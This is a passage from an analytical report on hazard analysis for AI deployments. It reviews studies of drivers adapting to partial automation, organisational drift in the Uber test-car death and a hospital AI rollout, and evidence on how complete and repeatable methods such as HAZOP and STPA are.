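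Repeated measurement takes a lot of data. The clinic would need about 200 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of errors that nurses miss. It would have to spread these errors over months, because if it planted them all in one week, the nurses would notice the worse drafts and read more carefully.

The radiology review suggests that one bias can turn into its opposite, as when an expert who starts out distrusting AI comes to rely on it too much. This is plausible, but the review cites no study that followed the same experts over time. The best repeated measurements of people supervising automation come from cars.

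### Drivers' attention over four weeks

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to film people using it. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 drivers Volvos with the Pilot Assist system for four weeks each. They measured how much of their time on major highways the drivers spent doing something else with their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

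The manufacturer's software updates divided the drivers into three groups. The table gives the percentage of driving time with such distractions.

| Group | Weeks 1–2, no automation | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, no automation | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

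Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, presumably because they were wary of it, but their distraction with the system later more than tripled. In a two-week trial, the automation would have appeared to make drivers more attentive.

Group C's drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with the system in both halves of the study. They may have had this bias from the first trip or adapted within days; a two-week average cannot distinguish the two. Unlike the other drivers, they had the newest software, were recruited for their greater use of highways, and received training that emphasised the system's benefits. Any of these could explain why their results differed.

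The striking figures for groups A and B come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in total, so 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes. Almost all of those minutes were spent eating, grooming or doing similar activities, and one or two meals at the wheel could account for much of the rise. Group A's rise was measured over about an hour of driving and was not statistically significant for all distractions combined. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, an earlier IIHS announcement, reported that drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month. That finding came from an earlier version of group A's data, so it is not independent confirmation.

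Another study casts doubt on automation as the cause. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) spent six to eight weeks following 30 drivers who were new to partial automation. The drivers did more secondary tasks as the weeks passed, but the increase did not depend on whether the automation was on. They may simply have become more comfortable in a borrowed car. The Volvo data partly fit this explanation, because distraction without automation also rose in groups A and C.

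At the start and end of the study, Strayer and colleagues also tested how the drivers reacted to a signal. At first the drivers seemed to pay more attention to the road with automation than without it. After six weeks their attention with automation had fallen, at least on the easier stretch of highway. These results fit the early caution of groups A and B, and suggest that some of the change does come from getting used to the automation.

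People who pay less attention to one task may do another better. In a letter about the Polish study of the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors may spend less time scanning each image and more time exposing the whole lining of the bowel. This division of labour would be sensible, since the software cannot mark a growth that the camera never reaches. It becomes dangerous if the software fails and the doctors can no longer scan well enough without it. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work with the AI off.

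### Satisfying a reminder without paying attention

Tesla's Autopilot, another partial automation system, reminds drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. In the cars studied in *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a sensor measured turning force on the wheel. If it detected too little, the screen showed a message and a flashing light. If the driver did not respond, the car played sounds, and eventually it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

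The 14 drivers, none of whom had used partial automation before, drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot over four weeks and received 3,858 reminders.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel after a reminder began | 2.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

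Escalated reminders fell by 64%, but the video suggests that drivers had not become more attentive. Between the first and fourth weeks, in the period from ten seconds before a first-stage reminder to ten seconds after it, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking away from the road and the display rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner once a reminder had stopped. They had learned how long they could wait and what would make the reminder go away. A company that tracked only escalated reminders would miss these changes and conclude that drivers had become more attentive.

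The sensor made this easy because it measured force on the wheel, which is only loosely related to attention. In about half of the first-stage reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but had not moved it enough. Attentive drivers therefore got regular practice at nudging the wheel to silence a reminder. In 126 cases, drivers nudged it without using their hands, for example with a knee.

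The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts is weak evidence about the others. The researchers coded behaviour only around reminders, so the drivers' attention could have followed a different pattern during the rest of their trips. About a third of the first-stage reminders also had no usable data on where the driver was looking.

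The reminders had some benefit, since drivers learned to respond before the warnings escalated. IIHS acknowledges in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that the overall effect on safety is hard to measure. Long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, but very frequent short lapses may leave too little attentive driving between them.

Users can comply with many safeguards on office software without paying the attention those safeguards are meant to prompt. If a clinic makes nurses wait ten seconds before sending a draft, some will read it and others will just wait. An analyst therefore needs to measure both whether nurses waited and whether they noticed problems in the draft. The software records the wait automatically, but measuring what nurses noticed requires planted errors or direct observation.

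### Compensating for known faults

Users can also learn where a system is weak. Drivers in a study by Strayer and colleagues used automation more than 70% of the time, but less when driving was more demanding. In surveys, they also reported using it less where the risks were higher. If they did this because they knew the system's limits, they were compensating for its faults and making driving safer.

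This is weaker evidence than the data on distraction. Drivers may have switched the automation off because it was annoying in heavy traffic, or it may have been less available on difficult roads. Strayer and colleagues found that drivers' trust in the automation did not appear to influence how they intended to use it, which makes learned distrust less convincing as a simple explanation. Their study was also not designed to test whether drivers got better over the weeks at recognising situations in which the system fails.

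People who compensate for a system's errors mainly correct bad output, whereas people who distrust the system in general also reject good output. An analyst can tell the two apart by comparing how often people correct wrong output and right output. If nurses rewrite 80% of the drafts with a wrong dose and 5% of the others, they are compensating for the model's errors. If they rewrite 80% and 70%, they are rejecting most drafts whether or not the dose is wrong, and wasting time on the good ones. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this sort of aversion may be one reason why the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software.

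Useful habits of compensating for a model's errors can also be fragile. A nurse who has learned that the model gets kidney doses wrong may never tell the vendor or the next new nurse. The model then seems safer than it is, because the record contains only the corrected replies. An analyst could find such habits before they are lost by comparing the model's drafts with the replies nurses sent and asking the nurses about their most common corrections.

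Liu and colleagues propose training people on a mix of good and misleading recommendations, so that they learn when to look for more evidence. This is a reasonable way to teach selective distrust, but trainers can only include the faults they already know about, and nobody yet knows how long the benefit lasts.

### What a workshop could have predicted

Before deployment, a hazard analysis team can ask how users might change, for example by using the guidewords for adaptation in the Utah worksheet. Judging from these studies, the team could often have identified the change but could not have estimated its size.

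| Change | What an analyst needs to observe | What a workshop could have predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on output without checking | Share of planted errors that users miss, from the first week onwards | Existence |
| Losing skill | Work without the system before launch, during use and after a break, compared with similar people who never had it | Existence only as a possibility |
| Shifting attention | What users look at and do, with and without the system, from the first day | Existence, but not how soon it appears |
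| Satisfying a safeguard | Whether users meet the condition and, separately, whether its purpose is achieved | Existence and likely form, from the design |
| Compensating for known faults | Corrections to right and wrong output, and extra checks that users have added | Existence for faults already known, neither for the rest |

The best evidence that a risk was foreseeable is a prediction recorded beforehand. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of deskilling in 2019, two years before the Polish clinics introduced their software, but later studies have produced conflicting results on whether it happens.

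Pedersen and colleagues provide a fairer test because they made specific predictions. When they planned their study in 2021, they expected the software to raise detection from 30% to 35% among both experienced and inexperienced doctors, and they expected the gain to last after the software was removed. Detection rose by 7.6 percentage points among the inexperienced doctors but did not rise among the experienced ones, and after adjustment neither group showed a lasting gain. Most workshops will have less to draw on than these researchers, who were specialists with access to several published trials.

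Satisfying a safeguard is the easiest of the five to foresee. Mueller and colleagues knew from earlier research that people quickly learn how long a system takes to issue a reminder, so they expected more first-stage reminders and fewer escalated ones. Their results matched this expectation, although they published the two together. A workshop could foresee this without the research by asking what is the least a user can do to stop a warning. For example, a nudge is enough if the sensor measures only turning force.

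A workshop can do more good by deciding what to measure before launch than by guessing how large a change will be. Budzyń and colleagues could detect a fall in what doctors found only because the Polish clinics had kept records of it from before the software arrived. The clinics had not recorded how long the doctors spent looking, and nobody could measure that afterwards.

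## How organisations adapt to AI systems

Users rarely control how much work they have. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study, for example, became busier because their clinics took on more patients. Managers decide how many cases each person handles, how many people share the work, and what happens to any time a new system saves. These decisions can reduce a safety margin even if every user stays careful.

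### Pressure towards the limit of safe work

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives the standard explanation of drift. It treats everyday work as a point that moves within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from financial failure. Staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves work away from unacceptable workload. Both pressures tend to push work towards the safety boundary.

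This can happen without anyone intending it. Staff vary their methods a little every day to suit local conditions, and Rasmussen compares these variations to the random movement of gas molecules. Staff learn from the variations which methods take less effort, while managers make clear which cost less. Safety campaigns push in the opposite direction, but only while they last.

Multiple safeguards can make the movement harder to notice, because neglecting one of them has no immediate effect. How much one person can safely leave out therefore depends on what others have already left out. In the clinic, nurses may skim drafts because pharmacists check the doses, while pharmacists may query fewer doses because nurses are supposed to read every draft. Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, schedule and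 berths had each tried to save money or time, and none could see the combined effect.

Rasmussen relies largely on accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. These cases show that drift can precede a disaster, but not how many organisations under the same pressures avoid one. The model also has no scale, so an analyst can use it to work out which way a practice is likely to move but not how far it is from the boundary.

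### What happens to the time that AI saves

Woods and other resilience engineers describe a "law of stretched systems", by which organisations soon use the spare capacity created by an improvement to do more work or to work faster. Rasmussen similarly observed that when a safety margin widens, people tend to adapt until they have used it up. If the improvement also leaves them less room to recover from a mistake, it can make the work more dangerous.

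As an invented example, suppose the clinic has six nurses who each spend five hours a day on messages. Without AI, a reply takes six minutes, so the team can answer 300 a day. With AI drafts, a reply takes four minutes, which saves the team ten hours a day. The table compares four ways to use those hours.

| Use of the saved time | Nurses | Messages answered a day | Minutes per message | Messages left over on a day without AI |
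|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it in reserve | 6 | 300 | 4 | 0 |
| Cut staff | 4 | 300 | 4 | 100 |
| Raise the target | 6 | 450 | 4 | 150 |
| Cut more staff and check drafts faster | 3 | 300 | 3 | 150 |

On ordinary days the clinic answers every message in all four cases, and raising the target helps 150 more patients, so the reserve looks wasteful until the AI fails. The last column assumes that when it does fail, the nurses can still write replies as fast as before. The last row shows both of Rasmussen's pressures, as managers save on salaries and the remaining nurses shorten their checks to get through the day.

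"Law" is too strong a word, since managers can decide to protect a reserve. Before launch, an analyst can ask who will decide how the saved time is used, and six months later can compare staffing, targets and checking times with their pre-launch levels.

### The Uber test-car death

The best-documented example involves technology that is now several generations old. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee known as the operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

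The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported the facts in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. When it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited a further second because engineers had added a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. By then a collision was unavoidable, and the system was designed to leave emergency braking to the operator in that situation. The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show.

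In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) looked for the causes of these events in 48 public documents. Eighteen came from the NTSB's investigation, seven from Uber and 23 from the press. Macrae labelled every relevant factor, grouped the labels and compared the groups with existing theories of accidents. This produced 24 patterns in five domains of risk.

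| Domain | What it covers | Examples at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How parts of the system depend on each other | Safety relied on the operator's constant attention; new software reached public roads with few checks |
| Organisational | Supervision, expertise and regulation | No safety plan or dedicated safety manager; one operator per car; little state oversight |
| Technological | What the equipment can and cannot do | Software did not expect people to cross away from a crossing; Volvo's own emergency braking was off |
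| Epistemic | What people know about the system and how they learn more | Staff took days to review some near misses; engineers made little use of simulation |
| Cultural | Shared priorities and beliefs | Leaders focused on miles driven; staff could not halt testing |

Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to monitor the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB, Uber said that using one person per car allowed it to run more test cars. This fits the law of stretched systems, because Uber used the effort saved by the tablet to do more testing. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people per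 car.

Macrae's other examples come from press reports. Uber disbanded a group of operators who tested the cars in difficult situations. In November 2017 it set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and within days engineers removed some of the cars' ability to brake in an emergency. Shortly before the crash, a manager warned that the fleet was producing more incidents than staff could review, and advised driving the cars no more than necessary.

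The NTSB's findings support most of Macrae's account, including the lack of a safety plan and the poor supervision of operators, but differ from it on three points.

Citing press reports, Macrae links Uber's move to a single operator per car with pressure to drive more miles. That is compatible with Uber's explanation to the NTSB, because running more cars would produce more miles, but the investigation did not establish that a mileage target was the reason.

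Macrae also writes that Uber kept no records of its checks on operators' in-car video, but the NTSB found that Uber did keep a record when a check revealed a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Managers therefore had good reason to doubt that operators were always watching the road.

The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It lists Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. It does not mention Uber's move from two operators to one in its statement of probable cause. Macrae gives that decision more weight because a colleague in the car can reinforce good habits.

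The facts in the NTSB's report suggest a further reason. Uber usually checked an operator's video only after someone had reported a possible violation. Once operators drove alone, no colleague was in the car to see them using a phone and report it. Removing the second person therefore probably made the video checks less effective too. A team reviewing the change in 2017 could have discovered this by asking what the second person did besides recording events.

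The team could also have found the gap in the software by talking to operators. Operators told the NTSB that they regularly met people crossing the road away from crosswalks. They prepared for this hazard every week, and their training included motorised dummies that crossed in the same way. The engineers had not designed for it, and the software could not assign such a person the goal of crossing the road.

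Uber put two people back in each car when it resumed testing in December 2018. It also added cameras that detect inattention, changed the software and let any employee request a halt to testing. Because Uber made these changes together, nobody can tell how much safety the second person added. Macrae's framework, which Macrae calls provisional, has a similar limitation. It comes from one accident, so it does not show how many other test programmes had the same weaknesses but no deaths.

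### A hospital and a university from the inside

Researchers can also study an organisation while it is adapting. Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, followed a public hospital in Brisbane, Australia, as it introduced software that marks possible problems on chest scans. They held 43 interviews with radiologists, trainees and radiographers (who operate the scanners): 16 in the year before the eight-week rollout, 9 during it and 18 in the year after. Nine people took part at more than one stage, so they interviewed fewer than 43 people.

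Staff had hoped the software would save time, but during the rollout many found that it produced too many images and marked things that were not there. Training was scarce, and one radiographer recalled that the department had not told most radiographers about the software.

Each radiologist then adapted to the software differently. Some read the scan first and used the software to check their conclusions. Some used its marks to decide where to look, then returned to the original images because the marks hid details. Others ignored it, including one who called it clutter. One consultant held finished reports for a few hours in case the software's results arrived late. Some also worried about who would be legally responsible for the software's mistakes.

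A hazard analysis team that recorded "AI provides a second check" as a safeguard would be right about only some radiologists. It would also miss the delay to finished reports, which could harm a patient even if both the software and the radiologist were accurate.

The researchers counted obstacles and helpful factors at each stage. The total number of obstacles rose from 56 before the rollout to 82 in the year after it, but the number of interviews also varied, so the stages are better compared per interview. Obstacles per interview rose from 3.5 before the rollout to 6.1 during it, then fell to 4.6 afterwards, while helpful factors rose from 1.1 to 1.6 to 1.8. This rough adjustment suggests that the rollout was the worst period and that conditions then partly recovered.

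The study does not support the law of stretched systems, because many staff found that the software saved no time. The department's backlog eased during the rollout, but staffing had also improved.

A study of one hospital can show that an adaptation exists and how it came about, but not how common it is elsewhere. Naicker and colleagues also had no usage logs or error rates, so they could not tell which radiologists' habits were safest. High staff turnover may explain some of the differences between the stages.

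*Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) is an insider's first-person account of a university project, so it can include things that staff might not tell a visiting researcher. The project aimed to let non-technical staff ask Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about spending from a staff development fund. The transaction log would grow to more than 35,000 rows a year for one faculty, more than Copilot could process at once. The narrator privately wrote a program that combined and summarised the data in short reports that Copilot could use.

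The account also describes a dispute with managers. One publicly questioned the narrator's job title, and a senior leader demanded central approval and a budget of zero. Lee and colleagues argue that organisations should treat workarounds like this as part of making AI fit the work and give staff a legitimate way to develop them. They acknowledge that the program became "shadow IT", software that operates outside official control.

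Their argument about usefulness is persuasive, but they do not report how accurate Copilot's answers were. If the program left out transactions with a missing date, for example, Copilot could give a confident total that was too low. A hazard analysis based on official documents would include Copilot and the transaction log but not the program between them. If the university later bought a model that could read the whole log, staff might keep using the summaries without knowing why they existed.

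The account of the dispute comes from one side, and the managers may have had good reasons to want central control. The account is still good evidence that a workaround can be essential to an AI system and that internal politics can keep it hidden.

### Errors that recur in older disasters

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that companies developing AI are repeating six well-known organisational errors. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model separates one kind of case from another. It does not measure how people use and manage the model, which also affects safety.

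| Error | Older disaster | Form it takes in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Challenger: knowledge about the danger of a cold launch was scattered | Companies treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety |
| Harmful incentives | Boeing 737 MAX: business pressure suppressed safety work | Companies reward launches and growth; safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | USS *Scorpion*: the US Navy shortened the submarine's overhaul before its loss | Companies race to release models |
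| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank: after a worrying stress test, staff changed the assumptions | Companies sideline research on harm |
| Belief that safe parts make a safe system | Chernobyl: operators and components interacted in unexpected ways | Companies rely on filters and guard models |
| Passing responsibility down | Air France 447: the pilots took most of the blame | The person who checks the output takes the blame |

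The comparison fits the last error best. The Uber operator was charged with negligent homicide, although the company had designed a job that required one person to watch an automated car for hours. Kroll and colleagues wrongly describe Herzberg, who was on foot, as a bicyclist, but this does not affect their point.

It works less well for the perception of risk. Kroll and colleagues maintain that people usually knew about the hazards before a disaster and failed to act. That is true of Challenger, where engineers warned against launching in the cold, but not of one of the paper's main AI examples, a healthcare model that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers in the United States had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not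 realise that their measure of illness would cause it. Protecting people who speak up might have saved Challenger but would not have helped with the healthcare model, because nobody had a warning to give, and the developers needed a better search for hazards.

The six errors also overlap, and the paper uses Chernobyl to illustrate three of them. An analyst who finds three of these errors in one company may therefore be looking at a single problem.

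The larger weakness is that Kroll and colleagues chose organisations that had suffered disasters. Suppose that 1 organisation in 1,000 suffers a disaster, and that 90% of those that do had a culture of permanent rush. If 80% of all organisations have such a culture, finding it in one raises that organisation's estimated risk only to about 1.1 in 1,000. If 20% have it, the estimated risk rises to 4.5 in 1,000. Nobody has measured these shares. Kroll and colleagues consider the preconditions of disaster widespread in the technology industry, which suggests that the errors are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for predicting disasters.

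Kroll and colleagues also offer a hopeful precedent. Large technology companies use an "error budget", an amount of failure that managers accept in advance, to help keep their websites running. Once a service has used up its budget, engineers can delay new features until it is reliable again. Managers can override the rule, but companies deliberately make this difficult. Error budgets could work against drift because managers decide how to balance speed and safety before anyone is under pressure.

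A company loses money when its website goes down and notices immediately, but a clinic may never learn that a patient took a wrong dose. The supplier of the clinic's AI model may also lose nothing from the error. An error budget for wrong doses would need a reliable way to count them and someone with a reason to enforce the budget, perhaps a regulator.

### Telling drift from useful adjustment

Before an accident, harmful drift and a useful adjustment can look the same, since both depart from the plan and make the work easier. The analyst has to find out what the old practice protected against and whether anything now protects against it. The table applies these questions to four changes at Uber, the Brisbane hospital and the university.

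| Change | Possible benefit | Possible loss | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator in a test car instead of two | Company can test more cars | Someone else watching the road, and a witness to phone use | Operators' attention on video, alone and in pairs |
| Radiologist reads the scan before looking at the AI's marks | Keeps a separate opinion | Little, apart from time | Problems that only the radiologist or only the AI found |
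| Radiologist holds a report until the AI's results arrive | Complete information | Treatment may start later | Length of delays, and how often the results change a report |
| Employee summarises data for an AI assistant | Assistant becomes usable | Central oversight, and continuity if the employee leaves | Answers compared with the full data; whether a colleague can run the program |

The Uber change was the most dangerous of the four because the company dropped a function without replacing it, and operators could look away many times without anything going wrong to warn them. Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to show people where the limits are and let them practise near those limits. The clinic could apply this by showing nurses which planted errors they missed and how fast they were reading at the time.

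The direction of changes can also suggest drift. Ordinary adjustments should go both ways, with staff adding checks when they are worried and dropping them when they are not. If almost every change over a year has removed a check or saved time, pressure is probably driving the changes. An analyst could list the changes and check, as the coding-agent study suggests, whether several safeguards are weakening at once. Such a pattern would not prove drift, because better equipment may also justify fewer checks, but it would show which changes to examine first.

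For all of this, the analyst needs to talk confidentially to the people who do the work as well as to their managers, which organisations may be reluctant to allow. The interviewer in Brisbane had no authority over staff and promised not to identify them to the department's leaders. At Uber, by contrast, operators who reported their own phone use risked dismissal. Appointing an official critic is not enough either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a person assigned to disagree had little effect because the others treated the disagreement as a formality.

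Incident records need to cover near misses, minor faults and changes to staffing or targets as well as accidents. Macrae recommends following aviation, where people can report safety problems without fear that their reports will be used to punish them. Someone also needs time to read the reports. Macrae proposes that an organisation run an AI system only at a scale where it can still learn from what happens. For example, if a clinic's reviewers can investigate 20 problem drafts a week and nurses report 50, the clinic should slow down or add reviewers before it raises its targets.

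Suppliers may know of faults that other customers have found but refuse to disclose them for commercial reasons, so the organisation should ask about them before signing the contract. The contract should provide for detailed usage logs and reports of similar incidents elsewhere, as well as notice of updates. It should also set out how staff can report problems to the supplier, since one Brisbane consultant knew of no way to give feedback on the department's systems. If the organisation cannot get these terms, the analyst should mark the safeguards that depend on them as unverified and not lower any risk ratings because of them.

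## How complete, repeatable and measurable the results are

A team can overlook hazards even with frank interviews, good logs and a cooperative supplier, and a second team with the same material may list different ones. Managers who use such a list to decide how many reviewers to keep need to know how far to trust it. Researchers have rarely tested whether hazard analyses of AI systems are complete or repeatable, so most of the evidence comes from chemical plants, mines and classrooms.

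### How many hazards analysts find

*Resilience of Process Plant* cites an estimate by Jouko Suokas and Veikko Rouhiainen that conventional methods such as HAZOP and FMEA identify just over half of possible major events. Nobody can count possible events directly, so researchers usually start from events that have happened. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (1988), Suokas and Pyy collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. They judged which contributing causes a team would have identified by applying HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods to the whole plant.

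The overall figure was 55%, with 66% for physical causes, 49% for human causes and 33% for causes in management and information, where many adaptations begin. Suokas and Pyy also expected analysts to cover management mainly in general terms. For example, a team at the clinic might write "poor supervision" without foreseeing that managers would raise the message target after three good months.

These figures could be too high or too low. Evaluators who know how an accident happened may overestimate the chance that a team would have foreseen it. But hazards that teams found and removed cause no incidents, so they are missing from the sample.

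Experienced analysts also miss hazards. The 2020 review cites Taylor, who carried out 92 risk analyses over 36 years. The plants later had 26 major accidents, and Taylor concluded that the hazard identification had been incomplete, although it had been rigorous and had covered human error. Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, traces many omissions to how teams search. HAZOP works more like a rule of thumb than an algorithm. A team can use the guideword "less" to decide where to look, but someone still has to think of a reason a nurse would read less.

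### Comparisons of STPA with older methods

Leveson and Thomas claimed that analysts find more with STPA, but gave no figures. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) provide some in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups, which analysed the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method for each system and wrote a joint list of safety requirements. The table gives the averages.

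| Method | Share of requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, which normally means the share of real items that someone finds. Here the share is taken only from what the groups listed, so a hazard that every group missed doesn't affect the score. The three averages also add up to 100%, which would happen if the researchers divided the length of each list by the combined length of all three, counting a requirement twice when two groups found it. The only other explanation is that the lists never overlapped, which is hard to believe for a train door. A group could therefore raise its score by splitting one requirement into three.

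The number of types of requirement, such as those about a missing input or a wrong output, is harder to inflate. STPA's lead over FMEA on this measure is small, and each average comes from only three lists. The STPA groups took 23% longer than the FMEA groups but listed 36% more requirements. They may have needed even more time, since the limit was two hours.

Professionals saw less difference between the methods. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* (Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, 2021) describes three one-day workshops on driverless haul trucks, automated coal cutting and a remotely operated processing plant. In each workshop, eight or nine people from the industry spent about 75 minutes per method on four methods: a general hazard discussion, a version of FMEA, STPA, and strategies analysis for enhancing resilience (SAfER).

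A team using SAfER comes close to asking how people will adapt. The team considers whether someone might follow the procedure, copy colleagues, act out of habit, guess or put the task off. It then decides whether the design should promote, prevent or tolerate each strategy.

All four methods produced similar information. Participants rated SAfER the most effective overall, at 3.96 out of 5, but the lowest rating was 3.70. The researchers had no surveys from after the haul-truck workshop, and no workshop completed a SAfER analysis. Participants used the methods in the same order each time, with STPA last, so they could reuse earlier ideas but may have been tired. Drawing STPA's control diagram took time, but it helped them agree on how the system worked.

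### Finding more hazards and finding the right ones

In this invented example, two analysts consider 100 things that might go wrong at the clinic. Experts regard 20 of them as real hazards. Analyst A picks 15 items, and the experts accept 10 of them. Analyst B picks 40, and the experts accept 14. B finds more hazards but also raises 26 false alarms, which the clinic's staff must spend time investigating.

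Researchers can combine both kinds of error in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). In the formula, H stands for hits, F for false alarms, M for misses and C for items correctly left out:

MCC = (H × C − F × M) / √[(H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)]

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the experts, and 0 means no better than chance.

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correctly left out | MCC |
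|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 10 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 0.49 |
| Analyst B | 14 | 26 | 6 | 54 | 0.31 |
| A, if the experts missed 10 hazards that only B picked | 10 | 5 | 20 | 65 | 0.34 |
| B, in the same case | 24 | 16 | 6 | 54 | 0.53 |

A scores better at first, but if 10 of B's false alarms turn out to be hazards that the experts overlooked, B scores better. The score depends on how complete the experts' list is, and experts are likely to overlook an adaptation that nobody has yet seen.

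Real tests have probably counted some valid risks as false alarms. Net-HARMS is a method for finding risks in individual tasks and in the interactions between them. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, compared participants' results with an expert analysis that two of the three researchers had prepared. Individuals did poorly, but each group's pooled results were much better. When an expert reviewed the false alarms, some looked like credible risks.

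*Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, used the MCC and found that Net-HARMS had weak to moderate reliability and validity. Researchers have also tested STPA alongside Net-HARMS and a third method. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but its reliability and validity were also weak to moderate, and the methods did not differ significantly.

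Pooling analysts' findings is an easy way to make the results more complete, but it has a limit. If three analysts each find 40% of the hazards independently, together they will find 78% (1 − 0.6³). If 30% of the hazards are invisible to all three, perhaps because none has worked on the ward, and each still finds 40% of the total, together they will find only about 64%. Adding a nurse to the team may therefore reveal more hazards than adding a fourth safety engineer.

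### Whether analysts agree

In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton had 30 expert analysts spend 180 hours in total on analyses with three systems-based methods. Across 360 comparisons, the correlations were positive but weak to moderate. Different analysts agreed significantly more when they used STAMP-CAST, which shares its theory with STPA. These experts were explaining past accidents, and analysts predicting how people will behave a year from now would probably agree less.

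There seems to be no equivalent test of FRAM. Staff at the Amsterdam children's hospital largely accepted the FRAM models of their work, but this does not show that another analyst would have drawn the same functions and couplings. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, Salmon describes the lack of evidence on reliability and validity, and the shortage of methods that can predict behaviour, as long-standing problems for systems methods in general.

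Analysts differ far more when they quantify hazards. In the European ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001), seven experienced teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that all the teams identified the most important hazardous events, but their frequency estimates for the same accident differed by up to four orders of magnitude. For a break between a truck and its unloading arm, the estimates ranged from about once in 500 years to once in 7 million years. One team estimated that ammonia from a ruptured ship's tank would reach a given concentration 65 metres away, while another estimated 10 kilometres.

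Many of the differences came from mundane choices. In one pipe-break scenario, one team counted 5 metres of pipe and two others counted 1,500. Teams also used different failure databases, or took different figures from the same one. Lauridsen and colleagues rated how the scenario was defined as the most important source of uncertainty.

Six of the teams estimated probabilities, and they agreed much more closely on how to rank the accidents than on the probabilities themselves. All six ranked a burst truck tank as the least likely accident, and four ranked a break at the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent failures each accident would require. It placed the burst truck tank among the most likely accidents and the break at the unloading arm among the least likely.

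A count of barriers doesn't show how well each one works. For example, the company with the coding agent would be wrong to count review, monitoring and automated tests as three barriers if its reviewers had stopped reading the code.

ASSURANCE was also a favourable case because its scope excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors. The teams could look up how often pipes break, but an analyst of the clinic has no comparable record of how often nurses miss errors made by a model that the vendor updated last month.

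Estimates vary less when analysts follow a prescribed method. *Benchmark risk analysis models* describes a later Dutch exercise with five sets of tools. The results were mostly within one order of magnitude of each other, and they differed little where official handbooks specified the figures. But analysts who take the same figure from the same handbook will agree even if it is wrong.

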